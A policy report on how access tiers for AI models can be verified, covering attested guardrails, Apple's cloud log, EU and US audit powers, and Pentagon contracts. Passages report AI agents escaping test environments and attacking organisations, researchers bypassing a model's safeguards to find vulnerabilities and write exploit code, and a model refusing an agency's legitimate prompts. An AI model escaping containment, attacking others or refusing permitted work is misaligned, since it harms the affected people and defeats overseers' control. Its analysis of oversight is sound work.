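*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest research to an access-tier receipt. The researchers put a guardrail, a program that checks what an AI agent receives and produces, in an Amazon enclave and made all the agent's traffic pass through it. The attestation covers the guardrail's code and a hash of the request and answer, while the developer keeps the agent's instructions secret.

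In tests, the checks caught all ten changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 to the attestation and all 100 to the answer. The enclave made the agent and guardrail 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation took about a tenth of a second. The rented computer cost 19 cents an hour instead of about one cent.

Llama Guard 3, the guardrail's classifier for harmful content, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. Because it ran on an outside service, the attestation showed that the program had called the service, but the user still had to trust the service to run the right classifier. A developer that wanted to attest to the whole guardrail would need to run the classifier in secure hardware too.

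Jin and colleagues require the guardrail to be open source so that users know what the measurement means. They acknowledge that a dishonest developer could use the published code to find ways around the guardrail. With access tiers, malicious users could do the same. A developer could instead publish only a commitment to its classifier and let an auditor inspect the classifier privately, but users would then have to rely on the auditor's judgement.

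### Apple's public software log

Apple already uses attestations and a public log on a large scale in Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that each device encrypts its request so that only servers with approved software can read it. The device checks that a server's measurement appears in the log before giving the server access to the request.

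Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant update comes out. Researchers can run it on a Mac and compare it with the logged measurement. Apple may start using a version before researchers have examined it, but if Apple later removed that version from the log, someone could tell.

The service also prevents Apple from giving particular users special treatment. Each request includes a single-use credential that confirms the request is allowed without identifying the sender, and an outside company's relay hides the sender's network address. An attacker who controlled one server therefore couldn't easily direct a chosen person's requests to it.

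A developer could adapt this for tiers by issuing credentials that reveal only the user's tier, such as "Daybreak Red". The server applying the safeguards then couldn't use account names to tell an auditor from other Red users. But hiding users' identities from the entire system would weaken the developer's monitoring for misuse and OpenAI's network restrictions on GPT-6 Cyber.

In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google Cloud, using hardware from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company keeps an append-only record of the machines involved and, for components that could expose users' data, requires attestations that rely on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that an updated security guide was due later in the year.

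### What a valid receipt leaves out

Apple's devices refuse to use unlisted software because their owners want privacy, but a criminal who receives relaxed safeguards by mistake has no reason to reject or report an answer that lacks a receipt. The developer could also run another copy of the model for contractors without issuing receipts. Encrypting the served copy so that only approved enclaves could read it wouldn't prevent this, because the developer would still have the original weights. An auditor would have to look for traffic without receipts in the computing and network records.

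A receipt also doesn't show that the developer should have admitted the user. The proof can confirm that an identity-checking company signed an applicant's credential, but the signature is still valid if the company accepted a forged passport. A receipt can't show that the account's owner has sold the login, either.

Secure hardware adds weaknesses. *Crossroads* (2026) cites attacks on deployed systems that let an attacker forge attestations. The risk is greater when the developer or its cloud provider physically holds the machines it is supposed to be unable to tamper with. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that a trusted enclave depends on components that users have to assume are trustworthy. Apple tries to reduce the physical risk by photographing server components in high resolution before sealing each machine, and an outside observer monitors its later checks. Apple also publishes an independent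 examination of whether the service's controls worked over a period, so the hardware's guarantees still depend partly on an ordinary control audit.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers. Someone who distrusts one manufacturer could then rely on another's attestation. But each enclave would hold a copy of the model and the test questions, so an attacker could steal both by breaking into any one of them.

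## What can regulators require and inspect?

A regulator may be able to demand records that a developer would refuse to give an outside assessor. But the laws now in force mostly regulate models and risks and have few provisions about users, so a regulator often has to argue that those laws cover a tier's rules.

### Four separate duties

Laws on advanced AI can require a developer to publish a framework (a document on how it assesses and limits serious risks), follow that framework, submit to an outside audit, or open its systems to a regulator. A developer could meet a publication requirement by promising to give its cyber model only to vetted organisations, even if it then admitted every applicant. If the law also requires the developer to follow its framework, admitting every applicant is a violation, but someone still has to discover it.

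| Regime | Publish a framework | Follow it | Outside audit | Open systems to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for developers that signed its Code of Practice | A summary, where needed to limit risk | Yes | Outside tests of the model, but no regular audit of the company | Yes, on request |
| California and New York | Yes | Yes | No | No comparable power |
| Illinois | Yes | Yes | Every year from 2028 | No comparable power |

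### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

Under the Act (European Commission, *Article 91*), the Commission may request the documents that the Act requires developers to write and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". This wording isn't limited to the public version of a model, so the Commission could ask for a tier's admission rules, its list of approved organisations or its request logs, if it can explain why it needs them.

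If that information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* gives it access through programming interfaces and other technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. Unlike outside assessors, the Commission therefore doesn't have to negotiate for access. The regulation doesn't mention staff interviews or internal messages, though, so the Commission would probably have to request messages under Article 91.

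The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of the Commission's own access. This keeps the developer from studying the test questions, but it might still recognise the account and apply special rules to it. Turning off logging could also remove the record of which safeguards ran on the Commission's requests, so in a test of access tiers, the Commission might do better to leave logging on for some accounts.

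*Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a developer up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover is above €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for intentionally or negligently refusing access or supplying misleading information. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

### How the EU Code of Practice treats tiers

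OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists restricting API access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. It also treats versions with different safeguards as versions of one model, so a developer can't leave a less restricted version out of its risk assessment by renaming it. Fable and Mythos would count as versions of the same model.

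Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report, which describes each version and how safeguards differ between versions. The report must also explain the limitations of those safeguards. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require, while the public gets at most a summary.

A Model Report should help the AI Office check whether the stated rules are complete, but a description of each version may be too general to show which rules apply to a particular user. For example, OpenAI could report that one version refuses fewer cyber requests from vetted organisations without mentioning the exception that gives Chloe, the bank employee in the earlier example, different safeguards from an independent researcher. The Code requires safeguards to be appropriate and to withstand attempts to defeat them, but it doesn't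 specify which documents an applicant must show to gain access or how often the developer must renew an approval.

Signatories must update the report if a change materially undermines their reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and if the change is deliberate, they must do so before releasing it. For their most capable models, they normally also send an update every six months. A developer that loosens a classifier between these updates has to judge whether the change is material. If it decides that the change isn't, the AI Office might not hear about it for months.

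The Code also gives outside evaluators access to models before and after release. After release, they get free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been assessed. The developer can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbour that Stanford HAI proposed, but they cover only evaluators the developer has selected under its published criteria. These evaluators could learn what a Daybreak Red user can do with the model, but not necessarily who the Red users are.

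If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the signatory has five days to report it. This deadline may not apply to cases like the reported unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview. If intruders use a restricted model without attacking anyone, the developer might call it a "near miss", an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't. A near miss can be a reason to update the Model Report, but the Code sets no separate deadline for reporting one.

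### EU enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's enforcement powers over these developers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission says in its guidance that it prefers to start with technical discussions and use formal powers if those prove insufficient. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could alert it to an undocumented exception it wouldn't have known to ask about.

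Most of the later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned incidents in which their agents escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies in November how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A breach of an access tier would be at least as easy to miss, because there might be no victim to report it.

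In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but a Commission official argued that the Act could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. This exemption should matter less for access tiers, because approved customers use the models for real work. But a developer might claim the exemption for a limited preview that it describes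 as testing.

### The US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also forbids materially misleading statements about that compliance. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms.

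All three laws cover tiers less clearly than the EU Code does. The Illinois law requires a developer to publish a model's intended uses and its "generally applicable restrictions", a phrase quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A developer could reasonably take that phrase to mean the public tier's rules, because the rules for Daybreak Red apply only to Red customers.

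The definition of catastrophic risk may leave a larger gap. Under California's SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs a model step by step arguably falls outside that definition, even though cyber tiers exist largely to keep such people out. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts regardless of human oversight. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois closely tracks California's definitions, so the Illinois law probably has the same gap. A developer that chooses to include its cyber tiers in its framework would still have to follow what it wrote.

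Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an independent audit every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the requirement applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. According to Carahsoft, a supplier of government technology, audits begin on 1 January 2028, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive them.

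The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. For an access tier, that could mean the kind of control audit described earlier. But Carahsoft says the audit tests compliance with the developer's own framework, so the developer can influence what the auditor checks by choosing what to promise. An auditor could hardly find a violation of "we limit access to trusted users", but could much more easily test a promise to admit only organisations that pass a business check and to remove expired accounts within a day. The audit could therefore encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks.

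The maximum fines, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, are small by EU standards. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, so a customer wrongly refused access or someone harmed by an impostor couldn't sue under it.

California legislators have also considered bills on who should do such checks. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but would not have required developers to undergo audits. In July 2026, DLA Piper (2026) still described the Illinois law as the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement. It also reported on a federal discussion draft that would have the government license organisations that audit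 large developers, and on a new Virginia law ordering a study of a similar system.

### The White House accord and the UK

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could ask the auditor it appoints under the accord to examine access tiers, but leaving them out would not break any law.

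The UK also relies on developers' cooperation. Its AI Security Institute can test restricted models when developers provide them, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber, but has no statutory power to demand a customer list. A government update in September listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

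### Who can use GPT-6 Cyber?

Suppose a regulator wants to confirm that only approved organisations can use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI restricts to separately approved Red customers. The Commission would start with the Model Report, which should describe how OpenAI limits access. It could then send an Article 91 request to OpenAI or its EU representative for:

- every account that can reach the model, including those of staff, contractors and outside evaluators;
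- the approval for each account and the admission rules in force at the time;
- records of which safeguards ran on each request over a chosen period;
- OpenAI's contracts with cloud providers and with partners that build the model into products.

The Commission could argue that it needs customers' names to assess compliance, because OpenAI relies on vetting to keep the model's risk acceptable, and nobody can assess that risk without checking whom OpenAI admitted. OpenAI might object that the names are unnecessary. The Commission's argument seems better, but nobody has tested it yet.

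If the records left doubts, the Commission could use Article 92 to inspect the live system and try to reach GPT-6 Cyber from an unapproved account. OpenAI might object that its customer database isn't part of the model. But its employees get access to the model through software that checks their permissions, so that software is hard to separate from access to the model. The objection is more plausible for passport scans and business references, which the Commission would do better to request under Article 91.

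Illinois could inspect much less before 2028. It could read OpenAI's framework, transparency reports and incident reports, and the Attorney General could act on an apparent violation. From 2028, OpenAI would have to hire an auditor and, according to DLA Piper's summary, give that auditor access to all necessary materials. If OpenAI had promised in its framework to admit only approved organisations, those materials should include the customer list and the live permissions. The state would receive the auditor's report, but not necessarily the evidence behind it.

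| Evidence | European Commission | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Admission rules | Model Report and an Article 91 request to OpenAI | Published framework, if it covers the tier |
| Approved organisations and live accounts | Article 91 request to OpenAI | OpenAI's auditor, from 2028 |
| Tests of the live system | The Commission or its experts, under Article 92 | OpenAI's auditor, if the audit requires them |
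| A customer's own logs | Copies held by OpenAI, or the customer's consent | Copies held by OpenAI, or the customer's consent |

Neither regulator could use OpenAI's records alone to rule out that a customer had resold its access. Articles 91 and 92 apply to the developer, so the Commission couldn't use them to search a customer's computers. The text of old requests may also be gone, because the Commission has five years to fine a developer for a violation but OpenAI normally keeps API requests for no more than 30 days. The Code requires signatories to keep descriptions of their safeguards for ten years, but these wouldn't show how the safeguards handled a particular request.

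### Customers and versions outside the EU

The AI Act covers any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, so the Commission could ask OpenAI for its records on an American bank that uses GPT-6 Cyber. The Commission would have good reason to ask, because someone could use resold access to attack a European company. These articles would not require the bank itself to answer.

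The rules are less clear when nobody in the EU can buy the less restricted version. After the export controls ended, for example, Anthropic at first restored Mythos only to US organisations, and it could have argued that Mythos wasn't then on the EU market. The Commission could have replied that the Code treats both as versions of one model and requires signatories to describe versions they only use as well as those they sell. But the Commission's power to fine comes from the Act, and the Code's broader definition may not determine what the Act covers.

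### Confidentiality

The Commission's experts must keep the information they receive confidential and maintain suitable security throughout their appointment. According to DLA Piper, auditors in Illinois must follow the developer's own security protocols and confidentiality requirements. This protects the customer list, but a developer could write protocols so strict that the auditor can't keep evidence for a later dispute.

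People who volunteer evidence risk being identified by the developer. Under the July regulation, customers who voluntarily give records to the Commission agree that it may share them with the developer during formal proceedings. Normally, only named outside lawyers and experts see the unredacted file, and they can't pass its contents to the developer. But the developer receives every document mentioned in the Commission's preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed. A security firm might hesitate to report problems with Daybreak if it thinks OpenAI could guess who supplied the documents.

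Redactions also make it harder for the public to judge an audit. A reader who sees only a favourable conclusion can't tell whether the auditor examined 20 admission files or 2,000. An Illinois report shouldn't publish the names of Red users, but it could give the number of accounts checked and errors found without identifying anyone.

### Auditor independence

The Commission chooses its own experts and has to consider whether they share ownership, management, staff or resources with a developer. It also has to consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission would therefore have to weigh Apollo's and METR's current assignments before appointing either, but the rule doesn't automatically exclude them. Excluding everyone who has worked with a developer would leave few people who know how these systems work.

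The Code defines an "independent external" evaluator as one that doesn't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and that reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. In Illinois, according to Carahsoft, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. But the developer still hires the auditor, and presumably pays the fee, so an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The federal draft would add a government licence but leave the hiring to developers. Illinois could weaken the incentive by assigning auditors itself, or by requiring multi-year contracts, which would stop a developer from replacing an auditor after one critical report.

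## What changes when a government is the customer or chooses the users?

A government can be a customer with its own tier, or it can decide who else gets access to a model. The US government did both in 2026. The Pentagon negotiated terms and models that the public can't get, and in June the administration restricted who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Anthropic's government exceptions

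Anthropic's general usage policy lets the company agree different restrictions with some government customers. According to *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, the company may let carefully selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence. The policy's bans on weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations still apply. Before agreeing to an exception, Anthropic considers the agency's legal powers, the safeguards against misuse, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency faces. The exceptions cover only models at the second level of Anthropic's risk scale, so an auditor would have to check the level of any model an agency uses.

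The Pentagon's terms in force in January 2026 also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of Defense. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The help page may differ because it is dated after the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out, or because Anthropic doesn't count a military's lawful operations as "malicious". Either way, someone who read only the help page wouldn't learn that Anthropic had ever allowed offensive cyber operations.

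Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Claude Gov's monitoring gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, unlike the classifiers on the public models. Anthropic can't see these scores, and it can't directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. The court described the usage terms as a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic can't enforce through technology.

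A control audit at Anthropic would therefore find the contract and the records of how Anthropic trained the model, but not the requests. The company itself may know little about how its tools are used. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the US military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

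Government users can also end up with rules that are too strict. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the CDC's access to suit its work.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction for a new deployment and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the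 department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

Anthropic refused. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind the upheld designation covers risks from "any person", while the law behind the other focuses on adversaries. The appeals court also thought that the designation was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term rather than to its advocacy. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a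 rehearing, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and the appeals court found this fear reasonable. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the CDC. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

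That reasoning complicates access-based safeguards. A developer must be able to block requests or update classifiers to enforce a tier's rules, and a department could now call those abilities a supply chain risk.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified use on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. OpenAI says it runs the models only in the cloud, keeps control of the safeguards, and involves employees with security clearances. It expects to use its classifiers to verify independently that nobody uses the models for these purposes. If the system works as described, OpenAI can see much more of how its models are used than Anthropic could with Claude Gov.

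The contract clauses OpenAI quoted are weaker than its summary of them. They allow "all lawful purposes" and bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The limit on high-stakes decisions has a similar condition. OpenAI says later changes wouldn't loosen the limits because the contract refers to these laws and policies as they exist today, but in the quoted text, only the directive on autonomous weapons is cited with a date.

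On 2 March, OpenAI announced additional clauses against "deliberate" surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. The word "deliberate" leaves it open to dispute whether the clauses cover data about Americans that an agency collects while watching someone else. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), wouldn't use the services without a new agreement, but the clauses OpenAI quoted don't contain this promise.

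The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the contracts of four AI companies and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document that would have required OpenAI to supply models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that wording, and the Pentagon says no active contract contains it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing marked this one as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation, and eventually said it wasn't final.

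OpenAI's denial may well be true. If the government's own lawyer could confuse a draft with the signed contract, an outside auditor should ask both parties for their signed copies. The contract of 27 February has a section with the same heading as the disputed one, but the government redacted all of its text, along with everything under "System Oversight". A visible clause confirms that OpenAI's engineers can work inside the military to help staff set up and use the system, but that isn't the same as checking what staff do with it.

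The public evidence for the main terms varies in strength:

| Term or safeguard | Public evidence | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Undisputed in court | Whether users complied |
| Anthropic can't see Claude Gov's risk scores | Undisputed in court | What the scores show |
| OpenAI's contract limits surveillance and autonomous weapons | Clauses quoted by OpenAI | How the rest of the contract affects them |
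| The NSA needs a new agreement to use OpenAI's services | OpenAI's account of the Pentagon's assurance | Whether the assurance is binding |
| OpenAI's classifiers run on classified requests | OpenAI's description | What they block, and how often |
| OpenAI's contract doesn't require "minimal refusal rates" | Denials by OpenAI and the Pentagon | The final text |

### The order against Fable and Mythos

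On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

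The order made access depend on users' nationality, which Anthropic had never needed to check for its public tier. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need internal controls for nationality.

The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration.

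Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, also found no risk beyond those other public models already posed. He said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, held Amodei partly responsible, saying Amodei had come to Washington in April and described Mythos as a cyber weapon. Sacks thought there was some truth in the warning.

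Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government approved Mythos for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. The original order was based on each user's nationality, but Anthropic described the June approval as applying to organisations. It did not say whether their foreign employees could use Mythos, so an auditor would need to see the approval itself to find out.

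A classifier aimed at one technique was part of the solution, which supports Anthropic's view that the problem was narrow. But outsiders can't tell what persuaded the government, because Anthropic also promised it early access to future models and their safeguards, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. It didn't think the June order met that standard.

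### GPT-5.6 Sol and the "trusted partners"

On the day the government approved Mythos for some organisations, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that the administration had asked for the restriction and approved the customers, whom OpenAI didn't name. OpenAI said the model didn't cross its own risk threshold, but acknowledged that combining it with other tools could create unforeseen risks. It accepted the arrangement as a temporary step and said this kind of government process shouldn't become the long-term default.

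Earlier in June, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models. A White House official denied approving or rejecting releases and said companies still decided their timing and extent, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a CNBC report. The official's account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the government had approved its customers, unless the official meant only that companies were free to refuse.

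The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership of the "trusted partner" programme as a sought-after way to get advanced models before the public does, and reports confusion about the programme outside the administration. A company left off such a list may not know whether to appeal to the developer or the government, and each could say the other made the decision.

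With so few customers, an auditor could check every file. But without the government's criteria, the auditor could confirm only that an official had approved each customer, not that the customer qualified.

### When the overseer has an interest

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finalised its testing framework in August but hadn't released it. The administration doesn't plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Critics object that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. Semafor's columnist replies that the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, and that the process gives the government a head start on new capabilities that could help it attack or defend computer systems.

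The head start is a legitimate reason for some secrecy, but an agency that wants a model for offensive work also benefits if other people get it later or with stricter safeguards. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's terms while it decided who could use Anthropic's newest models. Its approval therefore isn't independent evidence that the rules were fair, though none of this shows that it misused the June order.

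The government has also reduced what other evaluators can contribute. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing unit, had found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented the executive order. Readers therefore had to rely on Anthropic's summary of CAISI's finding.

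Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic didn't give the institute Mythos 5.1, but the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

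### Who could still check

Several bodies can see evidence that the public can't, but each depends on someone's cooperation or has limits on what it can do:

| Who checks | What they could see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Department records, and contractors' documents by subpoena | The Defense Secretary can stop an inquiry on national security grounds, though Congress must be told |
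| Congressional committees | Contracts, classified briefings and testimony | Subpoenas usually need the majority's support, and members generally can't publish classified findings |
| The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress | Agency records, including many classified ones | It can recommend changes but can't order them |
| Courts | Evidence relevant to a particular dispute | Someone has to bring a case, and the government can claim that evidence is a state secret |
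| Security-cleared outside auditors | Whatever the department and developer agree to show them | The government decides who gets clearance |

The inspector general is probably best placed to find out whether the military follows the terms on classified use. An inquiry could compare Claude Gov's risk scores with the requests behind them, or OpenAI's classifier records with the department's own logs. This approach would be less useful for a trusted-partner list kept by the White House, whose offices have no inspector general. A congressional committee could instead ask for the list, the criteria and any correspondence with the developers.

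The courts have produced the most reliable public account of Claude Gov, because the government did not dispute Anthropic's description when it had the chance. But the judges were deciding whether the government could exclude Anthropic, so they did not need to examine how soldiers and analysts had used the model. According to Steptoe, the appeals court's approach also has judges resolve ambiguities in the supply chain law in the government's favour.

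OpenAI's security-cleared researchers can't replace an outside auditor, because they work for one of the parties to the contract. An independent cleared team would need the consent of both the Pentagon and OpenAI, and the agreement should set out in advance what the team may publish. The team could publish how many requests it checked and how many violations it found without describing any military operation.
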